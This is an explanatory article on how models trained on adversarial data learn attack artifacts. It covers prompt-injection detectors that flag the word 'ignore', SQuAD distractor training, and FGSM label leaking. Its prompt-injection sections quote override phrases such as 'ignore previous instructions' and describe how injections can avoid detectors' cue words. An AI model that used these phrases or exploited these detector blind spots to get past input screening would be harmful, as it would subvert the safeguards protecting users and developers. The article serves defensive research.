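# Models trained on adversarial data: how they learn the attack instead of the task, and what happens when conditions change

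## What adversarial data is and how a model can learn the attack instead of the task

Adversarial data is training data that a person or program has produced to make a machine-learning model fail or to control what it learns. Developers often gather such data because a model trained on many attacks labeled with the correct answers should handle new attacks better, and often it does. But attacks produced by one method tend to share features unrelated to the task, and a model can learn those features. It may then react to harmless inputs that look like attacks, miss real attacks that look different, or even do better on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones.

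One example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model processes, to divert the model from its user's or developer's task. Some developers screen inputs before they reach the language model with a detector, a separate and much smaller classifier that labels each input as an attack or as harmless. Many injections contain a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) tested one such detector, ProtectAIv2, on the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", and the detector labelled it an injection. Its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the computation, fell overwhelmingly on "ignore". Some language models fine-tuned to resist injection make the same kind of mistake.

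The word "ignore" is an artifact here, meaning a regularity in adversarial data that comes from how the attack was made and does not hold for the task in general. A genuine feature keeps predicting the right answer when the attack method and the data source change. Here, that feature would be whether the text tries to redirect the model. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data because it uses an artifact or another accidental correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected examples that involve no attacker, including a classifier that recognised cows by the grass under them. In adversarial data, someone makes the attacks, and their method determines which regularities the data contains.

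### Where adversarial data comes from

Security researchers distinguish evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affects resistance to attack, makes this distinction. The altered inputs used in evasion attacks also become training data if a developer adds them to the training set.

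The most studied of these attacks are perturbations computed from a model. An attacker who can inspect an image classifier calculates which slight change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then makes all the changes at once. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Programs that attack text usually follow a rule, such as inserting a sentence, swapping a word or introducing a typing error, which leaves a similar pattern in every passage they edit.

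People can also write the attacks. A person writes a question, checks the model's answer, and keeps the question if the answer is wrong. The resulting dataset reflects the writers' habits as well as that model's weaknesses.

Developers of prompt-injection defences mostly rely on collections of attack prompts. Li and Liu assembled theirs from 20 public datasets, and it contains 15,666 injections and 61,089 harmless texts. Other collections are partly written by hand. *StruQ* (2024), a method for fine-tuning language models against injection, includes ten sentences that one person wrote to imitate attackers, beginning with an order to ignore all instructions and rules above. A model trained on such sentences could plausibly learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack. That ProtectAIv2 learned this way remains an inference, because its developers released the detector without the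 training data.

Planted poison differs from all of these in that the model is meant to learn the artifact. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that the model later gives the attacker's chosen output when the pattern appears. Unlearnable examples are more defensive. People add faint perturbations to their own photographs before publishing them, so that a network trained on the photographs learns little of use. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, report an argument from earlier work that most such perturbations work by offering the network a shortcut, and that noise is enough if a simple linear rule can sort it by class.

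### Perturbations within a budget

For images, researchers can define a small change exactly. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x, and a budget ε limits its size. Usually, no pixel may change by more than ε. Other rules limit the number of changed pixels or the total amount of change.

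The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on the image x. Its gradient with respect to x shows, for every pixel, in which direction a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that needs only one gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

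The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to +1 or −1, so the pixel moves up or down by the full budget regardless of the gradient's size. With ε = 0.03, a pixel of value 0.50 becomes either 0.47 or 0.53, unless its gradient is exactly zero, in which case it doesn't change.

Such tiny changes can overturn a classification because their effects add up across pixels. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If every pixel changes by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For an image of 784 pixels, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the total rises by 19.6. Random changes of the same size would largely cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. With ε = 0.25, one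 of their networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked images from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits.

A stronger attack takes several smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard practice for their experiments, it is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

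Here α is the size of one step, and Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Because the attack computes a new gradient at each step, a pixel can go up, then down, and end anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53. The one-step attack produces a far more regular perturbation, which affects what a network can learn from it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels so that it resists the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues computed half of the training loss on clean images and half on images attacked with the one-step formula. They computed each attack from the network's current state, so the attacks changed as the network learned. The error rate on attacked test images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on clean test images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. When they trained with random noise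 of the same size instead, the error on attacked images stayed at 86.2% or above, depending on the kind of noise, which suggests that the improvement came from the direction of the attack. However, the attacked test images were made with the same formula as the attacked training images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would survive a different attack.

Mądry and colleagues wrote down what the procedure should ideally achieve:

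minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst perturbation within the budget, and the developer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep the loss low even in that worst case. Nobody can check every allowed perturbation, so in practice an attack approximates the maximum, and the one-step formula does so crudely. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives some evidence that multi-step attacks approximate it well. When PGD was restarted from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered closely, without extreme outliers. The paper conjectures that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations. Even a perfect solution would cover only changes within the budget, so it would not guarantee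 good performance on a new background or a new source of images.

### Why ordinary training ends up with the artifact

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average loss on the training data. This process treats an artifact and a genuine feature differently only if one predicts the label better or is easier for the network to extract.

An invented example shows the first of these effects alone. A model has to sort inputs into two equally common classes, attack and harmless, and sees two features. The genuine feature points to the right class 80% of the time, the artifact 99% of the time, and within each class the errors of one are independent of the errors of the other. The best possible predictor adds up the evidence as log-odds. With g and a standing for the genuine feature and the artifact, each +1 if it points to "attack" and −1 if it points to "harmless", the score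 is

1.39 · g + 4.60 · a

since ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39 and ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99 = 4.60. When the two features conflict, the difference of 3.21 translates into a probability of 0.96 for the class that the artifact indicates. A model that outputs the more probable class will therefore side with the artifact in every conflict.

This is the correct policy on the training data, because the artifact is right in 96% of the conflicts. Suppose that when the model is used, the artifact points either way at random.

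| | Features agree | Features conflict | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 79.4% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Accuracy on training data | 99.7% | 96.1% | 99% |
| Share of inputs in use | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy in use | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Accuracy falls to 50%, the level of chance, although the genuine feature alone would still give 80%. The model remains just as confident, and when the genuine feature and the artifact conflict, it still assigns a probability of 0.96 to an answer that is now right 20% of the time. If an attacker could set the artifact at will, accuracy would drop to zero.

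The model in this example has learned the genuine feature correctly. The feature's weight of 1.39 is what it should be, but the artifact outweighs it. Four genuine features of the same quality would outweigh the artifact if they all agreed. Real networks may also learn genuine features that an artifact outweighs. Dolatabadi and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained on unlearnable examples still contain useful features, which a new linear classifier on top of the network can partly recover. An artifact that was right only 85% of the time would still determine the prediction whenever it conflicted with the genuine feature, but the model's confidence would be lower (0.59). If the developer added enough harmless inputs that carry the artifact to reduce its reliability to 75%, its weight would shrink to ln 3 = 1.10 and the genuine feature would determine the prediction instead.

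Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) state in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that a model trained to defend against prompt injection can lower its training loss by relying on a surface feature when that feature carries much more information about the label than the intent of the text does. In the invented example, the artifact carries 0.92 bits about the label and the genuine feature carries 0.28. Li and colleagues did not measure how much information each kind of feature carries in real training sets, and instead base their case on how defended models behave.

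Ease of learning also matters. According to the research summary in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easier features in place of meaningful ones whenever the easier ones are enough to classify the training data correctly. What counts as easy depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used this shortcut because of its design. An artifact in the data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model uses it.

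### What can change after deployment

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For a model that has learned an artifact, three kinds of shift should be considered separately because they cause different errors and require different evidence. That evidence comes from artifact tests, which are experiments that change the artifact while keeping the content fixed, or the reverse, to see which one determines the model's output.

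The artifact may also appear in harmless inputs, such as a programmer's question about ignoring a warning. The matching test inserts the artifact into harmless text. Li and colleagues designed such a test with three versions of each prompt: the original, a copy with a word such as "override" that is common in prompt attacks but also occurs in harmless text, and a copy with a neutral technical term of similar length and grammatical role. If rejections rise for the attack-associated word but not for the neutral term, the cause is the word itself rather than the oddity of an inserted word. This is stronger evidence than the attention weights in the "ignore" example, because a network can attend to a word without basing its decision on it.

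To find candidate words, Li and Liu ranked all words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless texts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the injections. They filtered the list and had a language model write harmless sentences around the remaining words. A detector can be tested on these prompts by its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it labels as attacks. This rate varies considerably among recent detectors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the detector Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one attack-associated word and 10.62% of those with three, while ShieldGemma and the paper's own detector flagged none. Granite's increase suggests that the words have an effect, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because the prompts with three words are different sentences from those with one.

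Real attacks can also lack the artifact. An injection can say "from now on your task is" and never use the word "ignore", or it can sit in a kind of file that the training attacks seldom used. Li and Liu noticed that some formats popular with attackers, such as tables in CSV files, were rare in the public datasets, and generated 435 extra samples in 17 formats to fill the gap. The artifact test for this case keeps the malicious instruction and removes or replaces the artifact. A model that relied on the artifact will miss attacks that it caught before. Misplaced sensitivity is responding to an artifact where it means nothing, or failing to respond to a real attack that lacks it, and the same model can do both.

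A detector that has learned no artifact can still score much worse when the share of attacks among all inputs changes. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of all inputs are attacks, 99% of its alarms are correct. If one input in a thousand is an attack, only 9% are correct, although the detector treats each input exactly as before. The usual summary score, F1, does not show the reason because it combines two measures into one number. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches. Here F1 falls from 0.99 to 0.17 while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. An artifact test should find nothing in such a case, and a researcher can reproduce the drop by mixing the old test inputs in the new proportions. If recall or the false-positive rate has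 also changed, the new share of attacks cannot be the full explanation.

### Why a test set made by the same attack cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set. If an attack produced the data, the artifact is equally reliable in both sets. In the 80%/99% example, a model that follows the artifact would score 99% on the test set, and a model that uses only the genuine feature would score 80%. A developer who chose by test score would therefore choose the model that later fails. More data of the same kind would only make the two scores more precise.

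At least three rules fit the stars and moons dataset from Geirhos and colleagues. A network can classify the images by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules do well on test images from the same source. They give different answers only on images that break the link between position and class, or between size and class. On images that broke the link with position, the network did no better than random guessing. Geirhos and colleagues add that the network cannot infer the right rule from the training data, so the designer has to supply that knowledge when testing it.

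Varying the wording of the attack helps a little. *StruQ* used one person to write the attack sentences for training and another to write those for testing, so that the two sets would differ. This helps catch a model that has only memorised ten sentences. But both sets still consist of commands to ignore earlier instructions, so neither tests how the model handles harmless text that resembles them.

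The choice of what to score matters as much as the choice of inputs. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating, editing or extracting information from texts that contained a sentence phrased as an instruction. A model should neither obey that sentence nor omit it, since the task may need it. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned with a defence called SecAlign, it avoided obeying in 99.3% of cases, but the share of cases in which it kept the content it should have kept fell from 92.3% to 73.9%. A benchmark that counts only successful attacks would not have detected this drop.

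## Reading-comprehension models trained on inserted distractor sentences

An early case of a model learning the attack comes from reading comprehension, the task of answering a question from a paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) wrote a program that adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph and retrained a model on its output. The retrained model resisted the attack until they moved the sentence and changed the names in it.

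They used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a run of words in the paragraph, and models of the time typically predicted where it starts and ends. Researchers score each predicted answer from 0 to 100 with a version of F1 that measures how much its words overlap with those of the correct answer, then average the scores over all questions.

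### How AddSent writes a distractor

The program AddSent generates distractors, sentences that resemble the question but don't answer it. Jia and Liang illustrate this with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. AddSent alters the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replaces names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
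2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each by hand. The answer in this example gets "Central Park", and any person's name gets "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 grammatical rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers correct the sentence independently, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer. AddSent tries the remaining versions on the model, keeps the one that yields the worst answer, and appends it to the paragraph.

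Jia and Liang put the distractor at the end of the paragraph, a choice they called somewhat arbitrary. They could have put it first, although readers expect a topic sentence there. Putting it in the middle might have separated a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the distractor. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop arose because AddSent counts the worst result from up to five distractors per question. With one randomly chosen distractor per question, people still scored 89.2, so the questions remained answerable.

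### Retraining on the attack

Jia and Liang then trained BiDAF, one of the four models, from scratch on the original training data plus attacked copies of it. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they stopped after the third step and used the uncorrected sentences. For comparison, they trained a second BiDAF on the original data alone.

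Retraining raised F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered F1 on ordinary questions only slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1. Jia and Liang then built AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". On AddSentMod, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the model trained without distractors scored 34.3, a gain of 4.9 points compared with 35.6 on AddSent.

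AddSentMod tests whether a model has learned artifacts, because it keeps the real difficulty of the task the same. The distractor is still an altered copy of the question that doesn't answer it, so a model that had learned to detect the alterations should have done about as well as before. Moving the distractor to the front doesn't make the task harder, since the model without retraining scored almost the same on both versions. The retrained model had not just learned to spot clumsy grammar, because it trained on raw sentences but still handled the corrected ones in AddSent well.

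Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. But AddSentMod changes both the position of the inserted sentence and the fake answers, so its score doesn't show how much each learned behavior contributed.

### Position mattered more than names

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tested the effect of distractor placement. They used a stronger relative of BiDAF and inserted distractors into 20% of the training paragraphs. When the training distractors always came last, the model scored 79.5 on test paragraphs with the distractor last and 52.0 on those with it first. When the training distractors always came first, it scored 79.8 with the distractor first and 60.2 with it last. A model without adversarial training scored about 42 on either placement. Both adversarially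 trained models did better than that even on the unfamiliar placement, so they had learned something besides position.

Changing the fake answers had a smaller effect. A model trained with AddSent's fixed fake answers scored 77.4 on distractors with those answers and 73.7 on distractors with new ones. For a model trained with varied fake answers, the difference was 0.4 points.

Wang and Bansal also tried to predict the effect of placing distractors between the beginning and end of the paragraph. They assumed that a model learns how often distractors appear in each position, counting from both the beginning and the end. SQuAD paragraphs are short, typically three to seven sentences, so a distractor in sixth position tends to be near the end. A model trained on such distractors should therefore do much better when the test distractor comes last than when it comes first, while a model trained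 on distractors in third position should show only a slight difference. The differences were 13.3 and 2.7 points, respectively. This pattern is hard to explain unless the models had learned where distractors usually appear.

Their remedy, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place and draws the fake answer at random from all SQuAD answers of the same type. The table gives F1 for the same model after three kinds of training.

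| Training data | Ordinary questions | Distractor last (AddSent) | Distractor first | Distractor at a random place | Distractor first, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Training on AddSent raised the model's score on AddSentMod by 4.9 points, the same gain BiDAF had shown the year before. The model still scored 32.7 points lower on AddSentMod than on AddSent. Moving the distractor accounts for 27.6 of those points, and changing the names accounts for the other 5.1. When trained on AddSentDiverse, the model scores nearly the same on each variant but loses about one point on ordinary questions.

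However, the model trained with AddSentDiverse scored slightly lower on AddSent than the one trained with AddSent, so testing on the original attack would have made the model that relies on position look better.

### What random placement leaves unchanged

Wang and Bansal randomised the two regularities they knew of, but all their distractors, in training and in testing, still come from AddSent. This procedure adds a single sentence modelled on the question, changing a name, a number or a word that has an antonym. A model might score 77 on every variant by learning to recognise sentences made this way. The results therefore show that the model no longer depends on position or on a list of names, but they don't show how it would respond to another kind of misleading sentence.

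Wang and Bansal's test sets didn't include AddAny, an attack Jia and Liang had already published that could have been a harder test. AddAny searches for ten words that mislead the model, without regard for grammar, and it lowered the original BiDAF's F1 to 4.8. Questions that people write to fool a model would have been another test, though they have artifacts of their own.

Wang and Bansal also had the model mark each question word that had a synonym or antonym in the paragraph, and each paragraph word that had one in the question. After adversarial training, the marks raised F1 on AddSent from 76.95 to 78.91 and on ordinary questions from 83.49 to 84.49, almost back to the level before adversarial training. Without adversarial training, they added only about two points on AddSent, probably because overlooking an antonym rarely leads to a wrong answer on ordinary SQuAD questions. Antonyms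 matter for meaning, so the model seems to have improved at the task itself. But the marks raise a similar doubt, because they came from WordNet, which is also where AddSent gets its antonyms. They might have missed a distractor that expressed the opposite in words missing from WordNet.

### When the true answer comes last

If a model has learned to ignore the last sentence, it should also miss correct answers there. Moving the distractor to the front doesn't directly measure this other effect of misplaced sensitivity. Neither Jia and Liang nor Wang and Bansal report a separate score for paragraphs whose correct answer is in the last sentence.

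The retrained BiDAF probably learned a conditional rule, such as avoiding answers from the last sentence when another sentence also resembles the question. Its scores on ordinary questions give some indirect evidence for this. If one SQuAD answer in ten were in the last sentence and the model always ignored that sentence, its F1 on ordinary questions should have fallen by about 7 points, but it fell by 0.7. The training data would have favoured a conditional rule because about half the paragraphs were originals, which had no distractor and sometimes had the answer at the end. The AddSentMod paragraphs with the distractor first and the true answer last are the most likely to reveal such a rule.

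Liu, Schwartz and Smith later found a larger loss in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019). After a BiDAF model had finished its ordinary training, they trained it further on 400 AddSent examples. This closed more than 60% of the gap in performance between ordinary and attacked questions, but performance on ordinary questions fell by about 7%. They suspected that the model was exploiting the position of the distractor, but they didn't break the loss down by where the answers appeared in the passage.

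Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, came closer to a test. They shuffled all the sentences of the attacked paragraphs, which puts some true answers last and most distractors somewhere else. Before any training on distractors, their small model scored 71.0 on the unshuffled paragraphs and 69.1 on the shuffled ones. After fine-tuning on 700 examples, it scored 81.3 and 73.9. The difference grew from 2.0 to 7.4 points, which suggests that more than half of the improvement depended on sentence order. They proposed fine-tuning on the most ambiguous examples instead of random ones, which raised both scores but left the difference at 7.4. They give no separate figure for answers in the last sentence either.

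An experiment without an attack shows more clearly how much position can matter. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained the language model BERT on only those SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence. It scored 85.8 on test questions of the same kind and 12.1 on all the others. The smaller training set can't explain this, because BERT scored 85.1 on the whole test set when trained on a random sample of equal size, but 37.5 when trained on the first-sentence questions. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the training paragraphs, the score recovered to 81.9.

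They also found a remedy that leaves the data as they are. During training, they added a bonus to the model's score for every word in the first sentence:

p̂ = softmax( log p + g · b )

Here p is the model's own probability for each word as the start or end of the answer, b is 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, and g sets the size of the bonus. Because the bonus favors the first sentence, the model has less to gain from learning to favor it. Ko and colleagues remove the bonus when they test the model. With g fixed at 1, which multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by 2.7, F1 on the other questions rose only from 12.1 to 18.7. When the model could adjust g during training, g averaged 7.4, which multiplies the odds by well over a thousand, and F1 rose to 79.8. The method depends on the same kind of knowledge as AddSentDiverse, because someone has to know that position is the problem.

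### Position artifacts in recent question-answering systems

BiDAF and its relatives are now dated, but newer systems also learn position artifacts. In many of them, a search program called the retriever finds and ranks documents, then passes them to a language model. The ranking can leave the same kind of regularity in the training data as an attack does.

*KVLink* (2025) gives an example with Llama-3.2-3B. Retrievers tend to rank the document that contains the answer near the top, and the model, fine-tuned on documents in that order, did much worse when the answer came later. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, found that ranked documents can also teach the opposite preference. They varied where the answer document stood and listed the other documents in ranked order, so that the most misleading ones came first. A model trained on this arrangement learns to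 distrust the early places. They derive this from how an ideal reader would judge whether the document xⱼ in place j holds the answer to question q:

log rⱼ = log π(j) + log [ F₁(xⱼ | q) / F₀,ⱼ(xⱼ | q) ] + c

Here rⱼ is the probability that it does, π(j) is how often the answer document stood in place j during training, and c is the same for every place. F₁ is the probability that the answer document has a given text, and F₀,ⱼ is the probability that a distractor in place j has it. Suppose that for some text F₁ is 0.6, while F₀,ⱼ is 0.3 in first place and 0.05 in tenth. The ratio F₁/F₀,ⱼ is then 2 in first place and 12 in tenth, so the text is much weaker evidence for the answer document when it comes first. By this reasoning, a model trained on AddSent would discount a final sentence that resembles the question, but would not have to ignore all final sentences.

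Experiments with Vicuna-7B, a small open language model from 2023, agreed with the formula. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 62.8% of questions correctly when the answer was in the first of 20 documents and 52.3% when it was in the middle. Fine-tuning on ranked distractors raised accuracy for the middle position to 65.4% but lowered it for the first position to 53.3%. Fine-tuning with the answer document placed at random and the distractors shuffled raised accuracy for the middle position to 65.2% and left it nearly unchanged for the first, at 62.2%.

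Retrievers can also learn a preference for one part of a document. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained separate versions of eight models as retrievers on questions answerable only from the beginning, the middle or the end of a document, or on an equal mix. All eight favoured the part they had trained on, despite their different designs. The equal mix reduced the relative gap between the best and worst positions by 56–87%, compared with the most uneven of the other versions. Standard benchmarks could have hidden this preference. On FEVER, where most of the evidence comes early, retrievers trained only on beginnings averaged 0.491 on a ranking score from 0 to 1, while those trained on the mix averaged 0.357.

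Some developers now routinely shuffle documents during training. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system trained with documents in random order so that the model does not learn to prefer any position. Shuffling the training data does not remove every effect of position, though. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared several kinds of language model on the same ten documents and found that the position of the evidence affected their accuracy in different ways, and that changing the layout of the prompt could matter as much as changing the kind of model. Position also affects some language models trained to resist prompt injection, which refuse harmless requests that come late in a prompt.

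## Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks

After training on distractors, the reading-comprehension models did almost as well on attacked paragraphs as on ordinary ones. Image classifiers trained on a one-step attack can do even better on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier experiments had used much smaller images.

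In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale," Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained the image classifier Inception v3, replacing half the images in each batch with copies attacked by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. Networks trained with one fixed budget, the most the attack may change any pixel, resisted only that budget, so they drew a new one for each image, up to 16 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. The trained network classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly and 86.2% to 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on the budget. With a budget of 8 levels, it made fewer than half as many errors on attacked images as on clean ones. Since an attack should make images harder to classify, something other than robustness must have raised the score.

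### How the true label gets into the image

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. It arises because the gradient in the FGSM formula depends on the correct label. For a network that gives each class k a score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities pₖ, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇ₓL = Σₖ pₖ ∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_y

The sum depends only on the image and the network. The last term depends on the correct label y, so the label affects which pixels FGSM brightens and which it darkens. Suppose a photograph shows a dog that could be a husky or a malamute. FGSM changes the pixels to make whichever breed is the label less likely, so the two labels produce different perturbations. A network that has learned the difference can identify the breed even when the clean photograph is ambiguous. The perturbation is an artifact because it predicts the label only when the attack program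 already had the label.

For a control, Kurakin and colleagues needed an equally simple attack that doesn't use the true label. They took one step towards the class that the network itself considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

This perturbation depends only on the image and the network, so it can't add information about the correct label. The table gives the accuracy of two networks, each trained on one of the attacks for the same number of steps and tested on that same attack.

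| Attack | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (uses the true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class (doesn't use it) | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

When the attack did not use the true label, accuracy stayed about four to five points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

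Kurakin and colleagues also defined a single image's label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after an attack computed with the true label, but wrongly after an attack computed without it. By this definition, the MNIST network from the first FGSM experiments had also leaked labels, for at most 79 of 10,000 test images. Nobody noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented, which kept accuracy on attacked images below accuracy on clean ones at that attack budget.

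"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommended that robustness tests compute one-step attacks from the network's own prediction instead of the true label. This corrects the measurement but doesn't make a network robust. A network trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack classified 1.5% of images correctly under a multi-step version of that attack with ε = 16, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training.

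### Catastrophic overfitting

Multi-step training gives better protection, but it can take ten times as long as ordinary training, so researchers kept trying to make one-step training work. Many of their networks became fairly resistant to both kinds of attack, then lost all resistance to multi-step attacks within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy against the one-step attack rose sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) points out that the network overfits to the attack and not to the training images, since the same change appears on test images.

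In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18, a common image network, on FGSM images made from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The collapse came in the 23rd of 100 epochs with a budget of 8/255, and in the 10th with a budget of 16/255.

| Network | Clean images | FGSM | Multi-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
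| Before the collapse | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| After the collapse | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

Clean images gave no sign of the collapse, and a test with FGSM would have made the network look nearly perfect.

### Attacking with random labels

In the table, accuracy after the collapse is 99.3% on attacked images and about 76% on clean ones. One common explanation was that FGSM perturbations become meaningless after the collapse, so the network treats attacked images like clean ones, but then the two accuracies would be equal. He et al. proposed instead that the network learns to recognise the label in the perturbation, and they tested this by giving the attack wrong labels.

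1. They took a collapsed network and a set of images, which they left as they were.
2. They assigned each image one of the ten labels at random, regardless of what it showed.
3. They computed the FGSM perturbation as if the random label were correct. The attack should then make that label less likely.
4. They classified the attacked images and counted how often the output matched the random label.

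The network trained with a budget of 16/255 predicted the label used to compute the perturbation more than 90% of the time. The match rate would be about 10% if the perturbations were meaningless, and lower still if the attack worked as intended. For example, the network would usually classify a picture of a ship attacked with the label "frog" as a frog. The perturbation therefore encodes the label, and at this budget it overrides the content of the image.

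At 8/255 the agreement reached only about 40%. If the network followed the perturbation on some images and ignored it on the rest, matching the random label by chance on a tenth of the rest, then it followed the perturbation on about a third of all images. The near-perfect FGSM accuracy at this budget would then have come from the perturbation and the image together, which indicate the same class when the attack uses the true label.

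He et al. also attacked a single image with each of the ten labels in turn, gradually increasing the perturbation. The probability of the label used in the attack first fell, as it should, and then rose as the perturbation approached the full budget. They called this self-fitting because the network learns to recognise information that comes from its own gradient.

### Removing one channel

In a second experiment, He and colleagues looked for the part of the network responsible. The first layer of ResNet18 applies 64 filters to the image, and the output of each filter is a channel. After the collapse, a few channels varied far more across attacked images than before, and many others hardly varied at all. When they removed the channel with the highest variance, FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.3%. Before the collapse, removing the most variable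 channel had lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points.

The collapsed network thus needed this channel to benefit from the perturbation, but hardly needed it to classify clean images. Without the channel, the perturbation became harmful again, so accuracy fell far below 76%. When He and colleagues set the channel's parameters to zero and resumed training, the network regained some resistance to multi-step attacks for a number of epochs.

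The channels' roles were less separate in WideResNet, a larger network with only 16 channels in its first layer. The same removal lowered its FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points and its clean accuracy by 10.4. One channel in that network evidently contributed to both, but much more to FGSM accuracy.

### A loss surface that bends

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had given a different explanation for misleading one-step scores. A network in adversarial training can lower its loss by becoming robust. It can also lower it by changing the shape of its loss so that the attack finds only weak perturbations:

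L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

FGSM relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction that increases it at the original image. If the loss bends sharply near that image, following this direction does little to locate the damaging perturbations. Researchers call this gradient masking.

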